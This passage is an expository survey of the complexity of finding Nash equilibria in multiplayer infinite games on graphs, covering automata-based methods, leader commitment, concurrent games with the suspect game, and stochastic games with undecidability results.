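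For Nash equilibria, the method applies the same idea to each coalition. The coalition against player i must follow π as long as she does and, if she deviates, keep her from any play she prefers to π. The play π is an equilibrium outcome exactly when every coalition has such a strategy. One extra bit in the automaton records whether ρ has left π, so each player's automaton has 1 + 2 · |V|² · |Aᵢ| states, which is 161 in the four-vertex game.

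To check all players, the automaton splits at the start into one copy per player, so the sizes of the players' automata add up instead of multiplying. For ten players with five-state automata, the sum is 50 and the product is 9,765,625. This approach also doesn't need a first Prover with restricted information, because all copies read the same input play π and their choices cannot change it.

An equilibrium exists exactly when this automaton accepts at least one play. The standard test for this converts the automaton into an exponentially larger one that does not split, but generates states only as needed, so the test uses polynomial space.

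### What the newer method improves

In the table, a constrained equilibrium must have an outcome that each player i prefers to a given lasso πᵢ of length |πᵢ|.

| Question | Bound from 2025 | Bound from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is a profile of finite machines an equilibrium? | PSPACE-complete | unchanged |
| Is a lasso an equilibrium outcome? | as hard as parity games | unchanged |
| Does an equilibrium exist? | time exponential in \|V\|, the product of the \|Aᵢ\| and the sum of the dᵢ | PSPACE-complete |
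| Does a constrained equilibrium exist? | time exponential in \|V\| and the products of the \|Aᵢ\| and the \|πᵢ\|, doubly exponential in the sum of the dᵢ | PSPACE-complete |
| Does some equilibrium outcome satisfy a formula of linear temporal logic? | not studied | PSPACE-complete |

A polynomial-space algorithm takes at most exponential time, so the newer method removes one exponential from the running time's dependence on the number of players. Bruyère and colleagues also give an exponential-space algorithm for finding a Pareto-optimal equilibrium.

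The existence problem is PSPACE-hard even with one player, in which case an equilibrium is a play to which she prefers no other. Bruyère and Raskin prove this with a game in which each play spells out a word, a proposed run of a nondeterministic automaton on that word, and a sequence of bits. The player only compares plays with the same word. She prefers accepting runs to all others and, between two accepting runs, prefers the one whose bit sequence has its first 1 later. If a word has an accepting run, she can therefore improve on any play with that word. So an equilibrium exists exactly when the automaton rejects some word, and deciding whether it does is PSPACE-complete.

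The bound for constrained equilibria assumes a different input from the September 2026 result that the problem is EXPTIME-complete for ω-recognisable preferences, which are a special case. In September, Bruyère and colleagues describe each payoff by its own automaton, while the February method takes one automaton per player that compares plays directly. Combining many payoff automata into one can make the input exponentially longer, so the two results can both hold even though they seem to conflict.

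### Committing to a strategy in advance

The February paper also considers a leader who announces her strategy and cannot change it. The other players, called followers, then settle on an equilibrium among themselves. Deciding whether the leader can obtain a play she prefers to a given lasso is PSPACE-complete if the followers choose an equilibrium that suits her. The problem is undecidable, even with a single follower, if her strategy must work for every equilibrium they might choose.

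The proof uses the infinite Post correspondence problem. Each letter has a left word and a right word, and the question is whether some infinite sequence of letters spells the same infinite word on both sides. For example, if a has left word 0 and right word 01, and b has left word 10 and right word 0, then the sequence a b a b… spells 010010… on both sides.

In the game, the leader names letters a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. After each letter, the follower asks for another or chooses a side. If he chooses the left side after aₖ, the token spells the left word of aₖ, and the leader then continues with an infinite word of her choice. Call this play Lₖ, and the corresponding play on the right Rₖ. The follower's preferences form a chain,

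… ≺ L₃ ≺ L₂ ≺ L₁ ≺ R₁ ≺ R₂ ≺ R₃ ≺ …,

but each link holds only if the words in the two plays fit together. Between L₁ and R₁, the complete words must be equal. Between Lₖ and Lₖ₊₁, the leader's continuation in Lₖ must equal the left word of aₖ₊₁ followed by her continuation in Lₖ₊₁, and the links on the right work the same way. The follower also prefers L₁ to asking for letters forever. All links hold exactly when the letters solve the correspondence problem, and he can then always improve.

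The leader's preference relation is empty, so no play meets her requirement. Her strategy succeeds only if the follower has no equilibrium response, which makes the condition "for every equilibrium" trivially true. The proof thus relies on the same kind of infinite ascending chain as the two-vertex game. It would not work if the follower had an ω-recognisable preorder, because such a preorder has finitely many classes and he would always have a best response. Bruyère and colleagues suggest ω-recognisable relations as a natural class for which the problem might be decidable.

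If the leader's strategy is fixed as a finite-state machine, one can build it into the arena and check the equilibria of the remaining game. Deciding whether this strategy meets her requirement is PSPACE-complete, whether or not the followers cooperate.

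## Simultaneous moves and chance

In a concurrent game, all players choose actions at the same time, and a table gives the next vertex for each combination. Turn-based games are the special case in which at most one player has a choice at each vertex. Bouyer and colleagues use the general model for timed systems, where every player picks a delay and an action, and the shortest delay determines the next move. Such a system has no turn-based equivalent, because the players don't know in advance who will pick the shortest delay.

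### Matching pennies without end

Suppose two players each show heads or tails at every step. The token moves to vertex s if the coins are the same and to vertex d if they differ. Player 1 wins if s recurs, and player 2 wins otherwise.

This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. A pure strategy prescribes a definite coin after every history, so an opponent who knows it can predict each coin. Every play has a loser, who can therefore gain by switching strategies. Player 1 can switch to one that always shows the same coin as player 2, and player 2 can switch to one that always shows the opposite coin from player 1.

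The punishment argument fails here because the game is not determined. Player 1 cannot guarantee a win, and player 2 has no pure strategy that always stops her.

Other goals on the same arena allow a pure equilibrium. For example, if player 2 instead wins when d recurs, the players can alternate between showing the same coin and showing different coins, and both win.

### Not knowing who deviated

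Even if the other players have time to react to a deviation, they may not know who deviated. Bouyer and colleagues assume that players see which vertices the token visits but not which actions the others chose. Bouyer and colleagues consider this assumption realistic for distributed systems.

For example, suppose players 1 and 2 each choose a or b at vertex v. If they choose the same letter, the token moves to a sink t. Otherwise it moves to vertex w, where player 3 sends it to a sink x or a sink y. Player 3 is indifferent between all plays, and the others have these utilities:

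| Recurring set | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| {t} | 1 | 1 |
| {x} | 2 | 0 |
| {y} | 0 | 2 |

Player 3 sees the token arrive at w but not the letters that sent it there, so her strategy must prescribe the same sink whichever player deviated. If it prescribes x, player 1 gains by causing a mismatch, and if it prescribes y, player 2 does, so t is not an equilibrium outcome. An equilibrium play cannot end in x or y either, because the player who gets 0 there could get 1 by choosing the same letter as the other. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium. If player 3 could see the letters, t would be an equilibrium outcome, because she could threaten to move to y if player 1 deviated and to x if player 2 did.

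If we add an edge from w back to v, and players 1 and 2 get 0 when the token goes back and forth forever, then t is an equilibrium outcome. In this equilibrium, players 1 and 2 always choose a, and player 3 always sends the token back. A player who deviates gets 1 if she eventually stops deviating and 0 if she never does. Player 3 does not need to know who deviated, because her response deters both.

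### The suspect game

Bouyer and colleagues turn this reasoning into a turn-based game between two new players, Eve and Adam. Eve tries to show that a given play π is an equilibrium outcome. At the start, every player of the original game is a suspect. Each round has three steps:

1. Eve proposes an action for every player.
2. Adam moves the token to the vertex that results from these actions, or to any other vertex.
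3. A player remains a suspect only if she could have caused Adam's move by changing at most her own action.

If Adam obeys, all suspects remain suspects. Eve wins if no permanent suspect prefers the resulting play to π. She also wins if no suspects are left, because then at least two players must have deviated, and an equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one.

The play π is the outcome of a pure Nash equilibrium exactly when Eve can propose it step by step, with Adam obeying, and she has a winning strategy if he disobeys at any step. With prefix-independent payoffs, this means the play must stay among the positions from which Eve can win.

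The table shows some rounds for the arena with the extra edge, where π goes from v to t and stays there.

| Token at | Suspects | Eve's proposal | Adam moves to | Suspects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1, 2, 3 | players 1 and 2 choose a | t | 1, 2, 3 |
| v | 1, 2, 3 | players 1 and 2 choose a | w | 1, 2 |
| w | 1, 2 | player 3 returns the token | v | 1, 2 |
| w | 1, 2 | player 3 returns the token | x | none |

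In the last row, only player 3 could have moved the token to x, but she could not have caused the earlier move to w, so Eve wins. While players 1 and 2 are suspects, Adam can only alternate between v and w forever or let the token go to t, and neither gives those players more than 1. Without the extra edge, Eve has to propose x or y at w, and Adam wins by obeying.

In a turn-based game, the only suspect after the first deviation is the player who owns the vertex where it occurred. Eve then has the same task as the coalition in the punishment argument.

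With n players there are 2ⁿ possible sets of suspects, but the number of positions that can arise is polynomial in the size of the input. If k players are all suspects after a deviation, each of them had at least two actions, so the input lists at least 2ᵏ combinations of actions for that vertex. This argument fails if the input describes the moves by formulas instead of listing them, and the constrained equilibrium problem is then PSPACE-hard even for reachability, safety and Büchi goals.

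### How hard it is to find a pure equilibrium

For win/lose goals, Eve only has to make sure that every suspect who loses in π also loses after a deviation. How hard this is depends on the goals:

- **Büchi goals.** The token must eventually stay out of the targets of all these suspects. This is a single co-Büchi goal, so Eve's winning positions take polynomial time to compute. The component algorithm for turn-based games then works with these positions in place of the guaranteed values.
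- **Co-Büchi goals.** The token must keep returning to the forbidden set of each of these suspects. Eve can visit the sets in rotation, and computing where she can do so again takes polynomial time. As in turn-based games, the difficulty lies in choosing the winners.
- **Parity and Rabin goals.** To defeat several suspects at once, Eve has to satisfy a Streett goal, which is coNP-complete to decide. With parity goals and a single suspect, she would only have to solve a parity game. The polynomial-time algorithm for parity games therefore does not make the concurrent problem easy.

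The next table gives the results of Bouyer and colleagues for concurrent games. "One batch of NP queries" means a polynomial-time computation that can query an NP oracle but must submit all its queries at once.

| Each player's goal or ranking | Does an equilibrium exist? | Does one exist within given limits? |
|---|---|---|
| a Büchi target | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| a co-Büchi target | NP-complete | NP-complete |
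| a reachability or safety goal | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| parity priorities or Rabin pairs | complete for one batch of NP queries | complete for one batch of NP queries |
| colour sets or a circuit | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| the highest index of a recurring Büchi target | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| inclusion of recurring Büchi targets | polynomial time | polynomial time |
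| whether all her Büchi targets recur | in NP | NP-complete |
| the lexicographic order on Büchi targets | in NP | NP-complete |
| the number of recurring Büchi targets | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| an arbitrary circuit over Büchi targets | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The question in the middle column would be trivial for turn-based games, where an equilibrium always exists. Here it can be as hard as the constrained problem. To see why, suppose we want to know whether some equilibrium gives player i at least k. We add a starting vertex where player i and another player j play matching pennies, each showing a coin. If the coins match, the token goes to a sink that is worth k to player i and is player j's worst outcome. If they differ, the original game begins.

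No equilibrium can end in the sink, because player j could show the other coin. Player i could reach the sink by changing her own coin, so every equilibrium must give her at least k. The new game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original game has one that meets the demand. This construction handles only lower limits. For players who want all their Büchi targets to recur, Bouyer and colleagues leave open whether deciding existence is NP-hard or can be done in polynomial time.

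Bhaduri (2025) shows in *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* that finding an equilibrium that meets a social welfare condition is no harder than the constrained problem. Finding a Pareto optimal one may be harder, except for Büchi goals, where the problem stays in polynomial time, and Muller goals, where it stays PSPACE-complete.

### Coin tosses with simultaneous moves

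Both examples that lack a pure equilibrium have a randomised one. In matching pennies, player 1 can toss a fair coin at every step. Whatever player 2 shows, the coins match with probability 1/2 each time, so s recurs with probability one. In the three-player game without the extra edge, player 3 can toss a fair coin to choose between x and y. Players 1 and 2 then each expect a payoff of 1 at w, which is no better than t.

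Coin tosses do not always help, however. In a well-known example, player 1 hides in a field and wants to run home, while player 2 waits outside with a single snowball. In each round, both choose at the same time:

| | Player 2 throws | Player 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 runs** | player 1 is hit | player 1 gets home |
| **Player 1 hides** | player 1 gets home | the round repeats |

The states "hit" and "home" are sinks. Player 1 wins if she gets home, and player 2 wins otherwise, including when play never reaches either one.

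If player 1 runs with probability 1/100 in each round, she wins with probability at least 99/100. A snowball hits her with probability at most 1/100, and if player 2 never throws, she eventually runs and gets home. With smaller probabilities of running, she can bring her chance of winning as close to one as she likes, so in an equilibrium she would have to win with probability one. But none of her strategies achieves this against every strategy of player 2. If there is a round in which she may run, player 2 can throw in the first such round and hit her with positive probability. If there is none, player 2 can wait forever. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, even though each player has a simple win/lose goal that depends only on the recurring set.

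Alluwaym and colleagues report that all concurrent reachability games have approximate equilibria, and that memoryless strategies are enough. For safety goals, exact randomised equilibria always exist. Bouyer and colleagues cite a proof by Chatterjee that approximate equilibria exist for two players with Büchi goals.

The suspect game does not apply to randomised strategies, because an unexpected move no longer proves that anyone deviated. Bouyer and colleagues cite a result of Ummels and Wojtczak that finding randomised equilibria in concurrent games is undecidable even if the arena involves no chance, so no other algorithm can replace the suspect game in general.

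### Vertices that belong to chance

We now return to turn-based games, but let some vertices belong to no player. From such a vertex, the token moves according to a fixed probability distribution. Even a pure strategy profile then produces many possible plays, and players compare expected payoffs, so the sizes of the utilities matter. Most of the theory concerns win/lose goals, where a player's expected payoff is her probability of winning.

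Chance also changes which sets can recur. A strongly connected set can recur with positive probability only if chance cannot move the token out of it. Such a set is called an end component. Once the token is inside an end component, the players can make all its vertices, and no others, recur with probability one by choosing at random among the moves that stay in the set.

*The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) corrects an inaccuracy in the 2004 proof by Chatterjee and colleagues that these games have pure equilibria for all ω-regular win/lose goals. The guaranteed value valᵢ(v) is now the highest probability of winning that player i can force from v. Each player has a pure strategy that remains optimal after every history that can arise under it. In the equilibrium, everyone follows such a strategy, and the others punish anyone who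 deviates.

The punishment argument then works as it does without chance, except that it uses probabilities of winning instead of utilities. The other players never mistake a chance move for a deviation, because they know which vertices belong to chance.

These equilibria may require memory. According to Alluwaym and colleagues, some turn-based games with chance have no memoryless equilibrium, even with randomised strategies and even if every player only wants the token to reach certain sinks.

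### Why required payoffs make the problem undecidable

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary turn-based game with chance has an equilibrium in which a given player wins with probability one. Ummels and Wojtczak (2009), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, proved this for pure strategies in games where each player wants to reach certain sinks. Their 2011 article extends the result to randomised strategies. The problem remains undecidable when players are restricted to finite memory without a fixed bound.

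The idea is to make player 0 simulate a machine with two counters, each of which can hold any natural number. The machine can increase or decrease a counter by one and test whether a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide whether such a machine ever halts.

Player 0 can represent the number n by sending the token through a coin-tossing vertex n times. All n tosses land heads with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and this probability encodes n. The other players check her arithmetic by comparing their expected payoffs with what they would get by leaving.

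Here is a simplified version of such a check. Suppose a counter has to increase by one, and player 0 represents its old and new contents by the probabilities x and y. She should choose y = x/2. A chance vertex selects one of two tests:

- With probability 1/3, player A wins with probability x, and otherwise player B wins.
- With probability 2/3, player B wins with probability y, and otherwise player A wins.

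Player A's total probability of winning is

x/3 + 2(1 − y)/3 = 2/3 + (x − 2y)/3.

Player B wins in all other cases. Either player A or player B can leave before the chance vertex, in which case player A wins with probability 2/3, player B wins with probability 1/3, and player 0 loses. Player A gains by leaving if x is less than 2y, and player B gains by leaving if x is greater than 2y. Player 0 can therefore win with probability one in an equilibrium only if x = 2y, that is, if she has increased the counter by exactly one.

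Each number appears in two successive comparisons, and this chain of checks forces player 0 to simulate the machine correctly. Whether a suitable equilibrium exists then depends on whether the machine halts.

Without chance, recurring sets cannot encode counters in this way, but other payoffs can. Bouyer and colleagues consider players who win if the token visits two sets of vertices the same finite number of times. The difference between the numbers of visits then serves as a counter. For goals defined by such arithmetic conditions, even the question of whether one player can force a win is undecidable.

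### Restrictions that make the problem decidable

*Decision Problems for Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2009) identifies several versions of the problem that algorithms can solve. The table compares them with the general problem for Muller goals and special cases of those goals.

| Equilibria allowed | Is there one with payoffs in given intervals? |
|---|---|
| any strategies, pure or randomised | undecidable |
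| finite-memory strategies | undecidable |
| memoryless randomised strategies | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| memoryless pure strategies | NP-complete |
| any strategies, but every payoff must equal a stated 0 or 1 | decidable, with a complexity that depends on the goals |

An algorithm can guess a profile of memoryless pure strategies and check whether it is a Nash equilibrium. Once the strategies of all players except i are fixed, only player i and chance still move, and the algorithm can compute player i's highest probability of winning in polynomial time.

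With memoryless randomised strategies, the probabilities of the moves are unknown real numbers. The algorithm guesses which moves have positive probability and writes the equilibrium conditions as polynomial equations and inequalities. Deciding whether such a system has a solution can be done in polynomial space. This bound would be hard to improve much, because the problem is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number. When Ummels and Wojtczak wrote, nobody knew whether that comparison could be done in NP.

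The last row of the table avoids undecidability because the exact size of a probability no longer matters. An equilibrium with the stated payoffs exists exactly when some profile meets two conditions. With probability one, the required winners win and the required losers lose, and the token never reaches a vertex where a required loser could force a positive probability of winning. This gives an algorithm with three steps:

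1. Delete every vertex from which some required loser can force a positive probability of winning.
2. In the rest of the arena, treat all players as one and find the end components that have exactly the required winners.
3. Check whether this single player can reach one of these components with probability one.

If any equilibrium meets the demand, then one in pure finite-memory strategies does too. For the problem to be decidable, the demand must fix every player's result. If it requires player 0 to win with probability one but allows the other players' payoffs to be anything between 0 and 1, the problem is undecidable again.

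The algorithm takes polynomial time for Büchi and co-Büchi goals. For parity goals, Ummels and Wojtczak showed only that the problem is in NP and coNP, but they noted that a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player parity games with chance would also give one for this problem. The algorithm for stochastic games reported in November 2026 solves those two-player games in polynomial time, since parity games with chance reduce to mean-payoff games with chance. The problem is NP-complete for Streett goals and PSPACE-complete for Muller goals given by colours.

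For Rabin goals, the 2009 paper states that the problem is coNP-complete, but this cannot be right unless NP = coNP, because the problem is also NP-hard. To show this, a Boolean formula can be turned into a game whose vertices are the formula's literals, with all possible edges and one player making every move. Each clause has a player who wins if at least one of its literals recurs, and each variable has a player who wins if at least one of its two literals does not recur. These are all Rabin goals, and all players can win together exactly when the formula is satisfiable. This argument does not come from a published source, but the 2011 article no longer lists coNP for this problem and instead lists the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with logarithmically many queries to an NP oracle.
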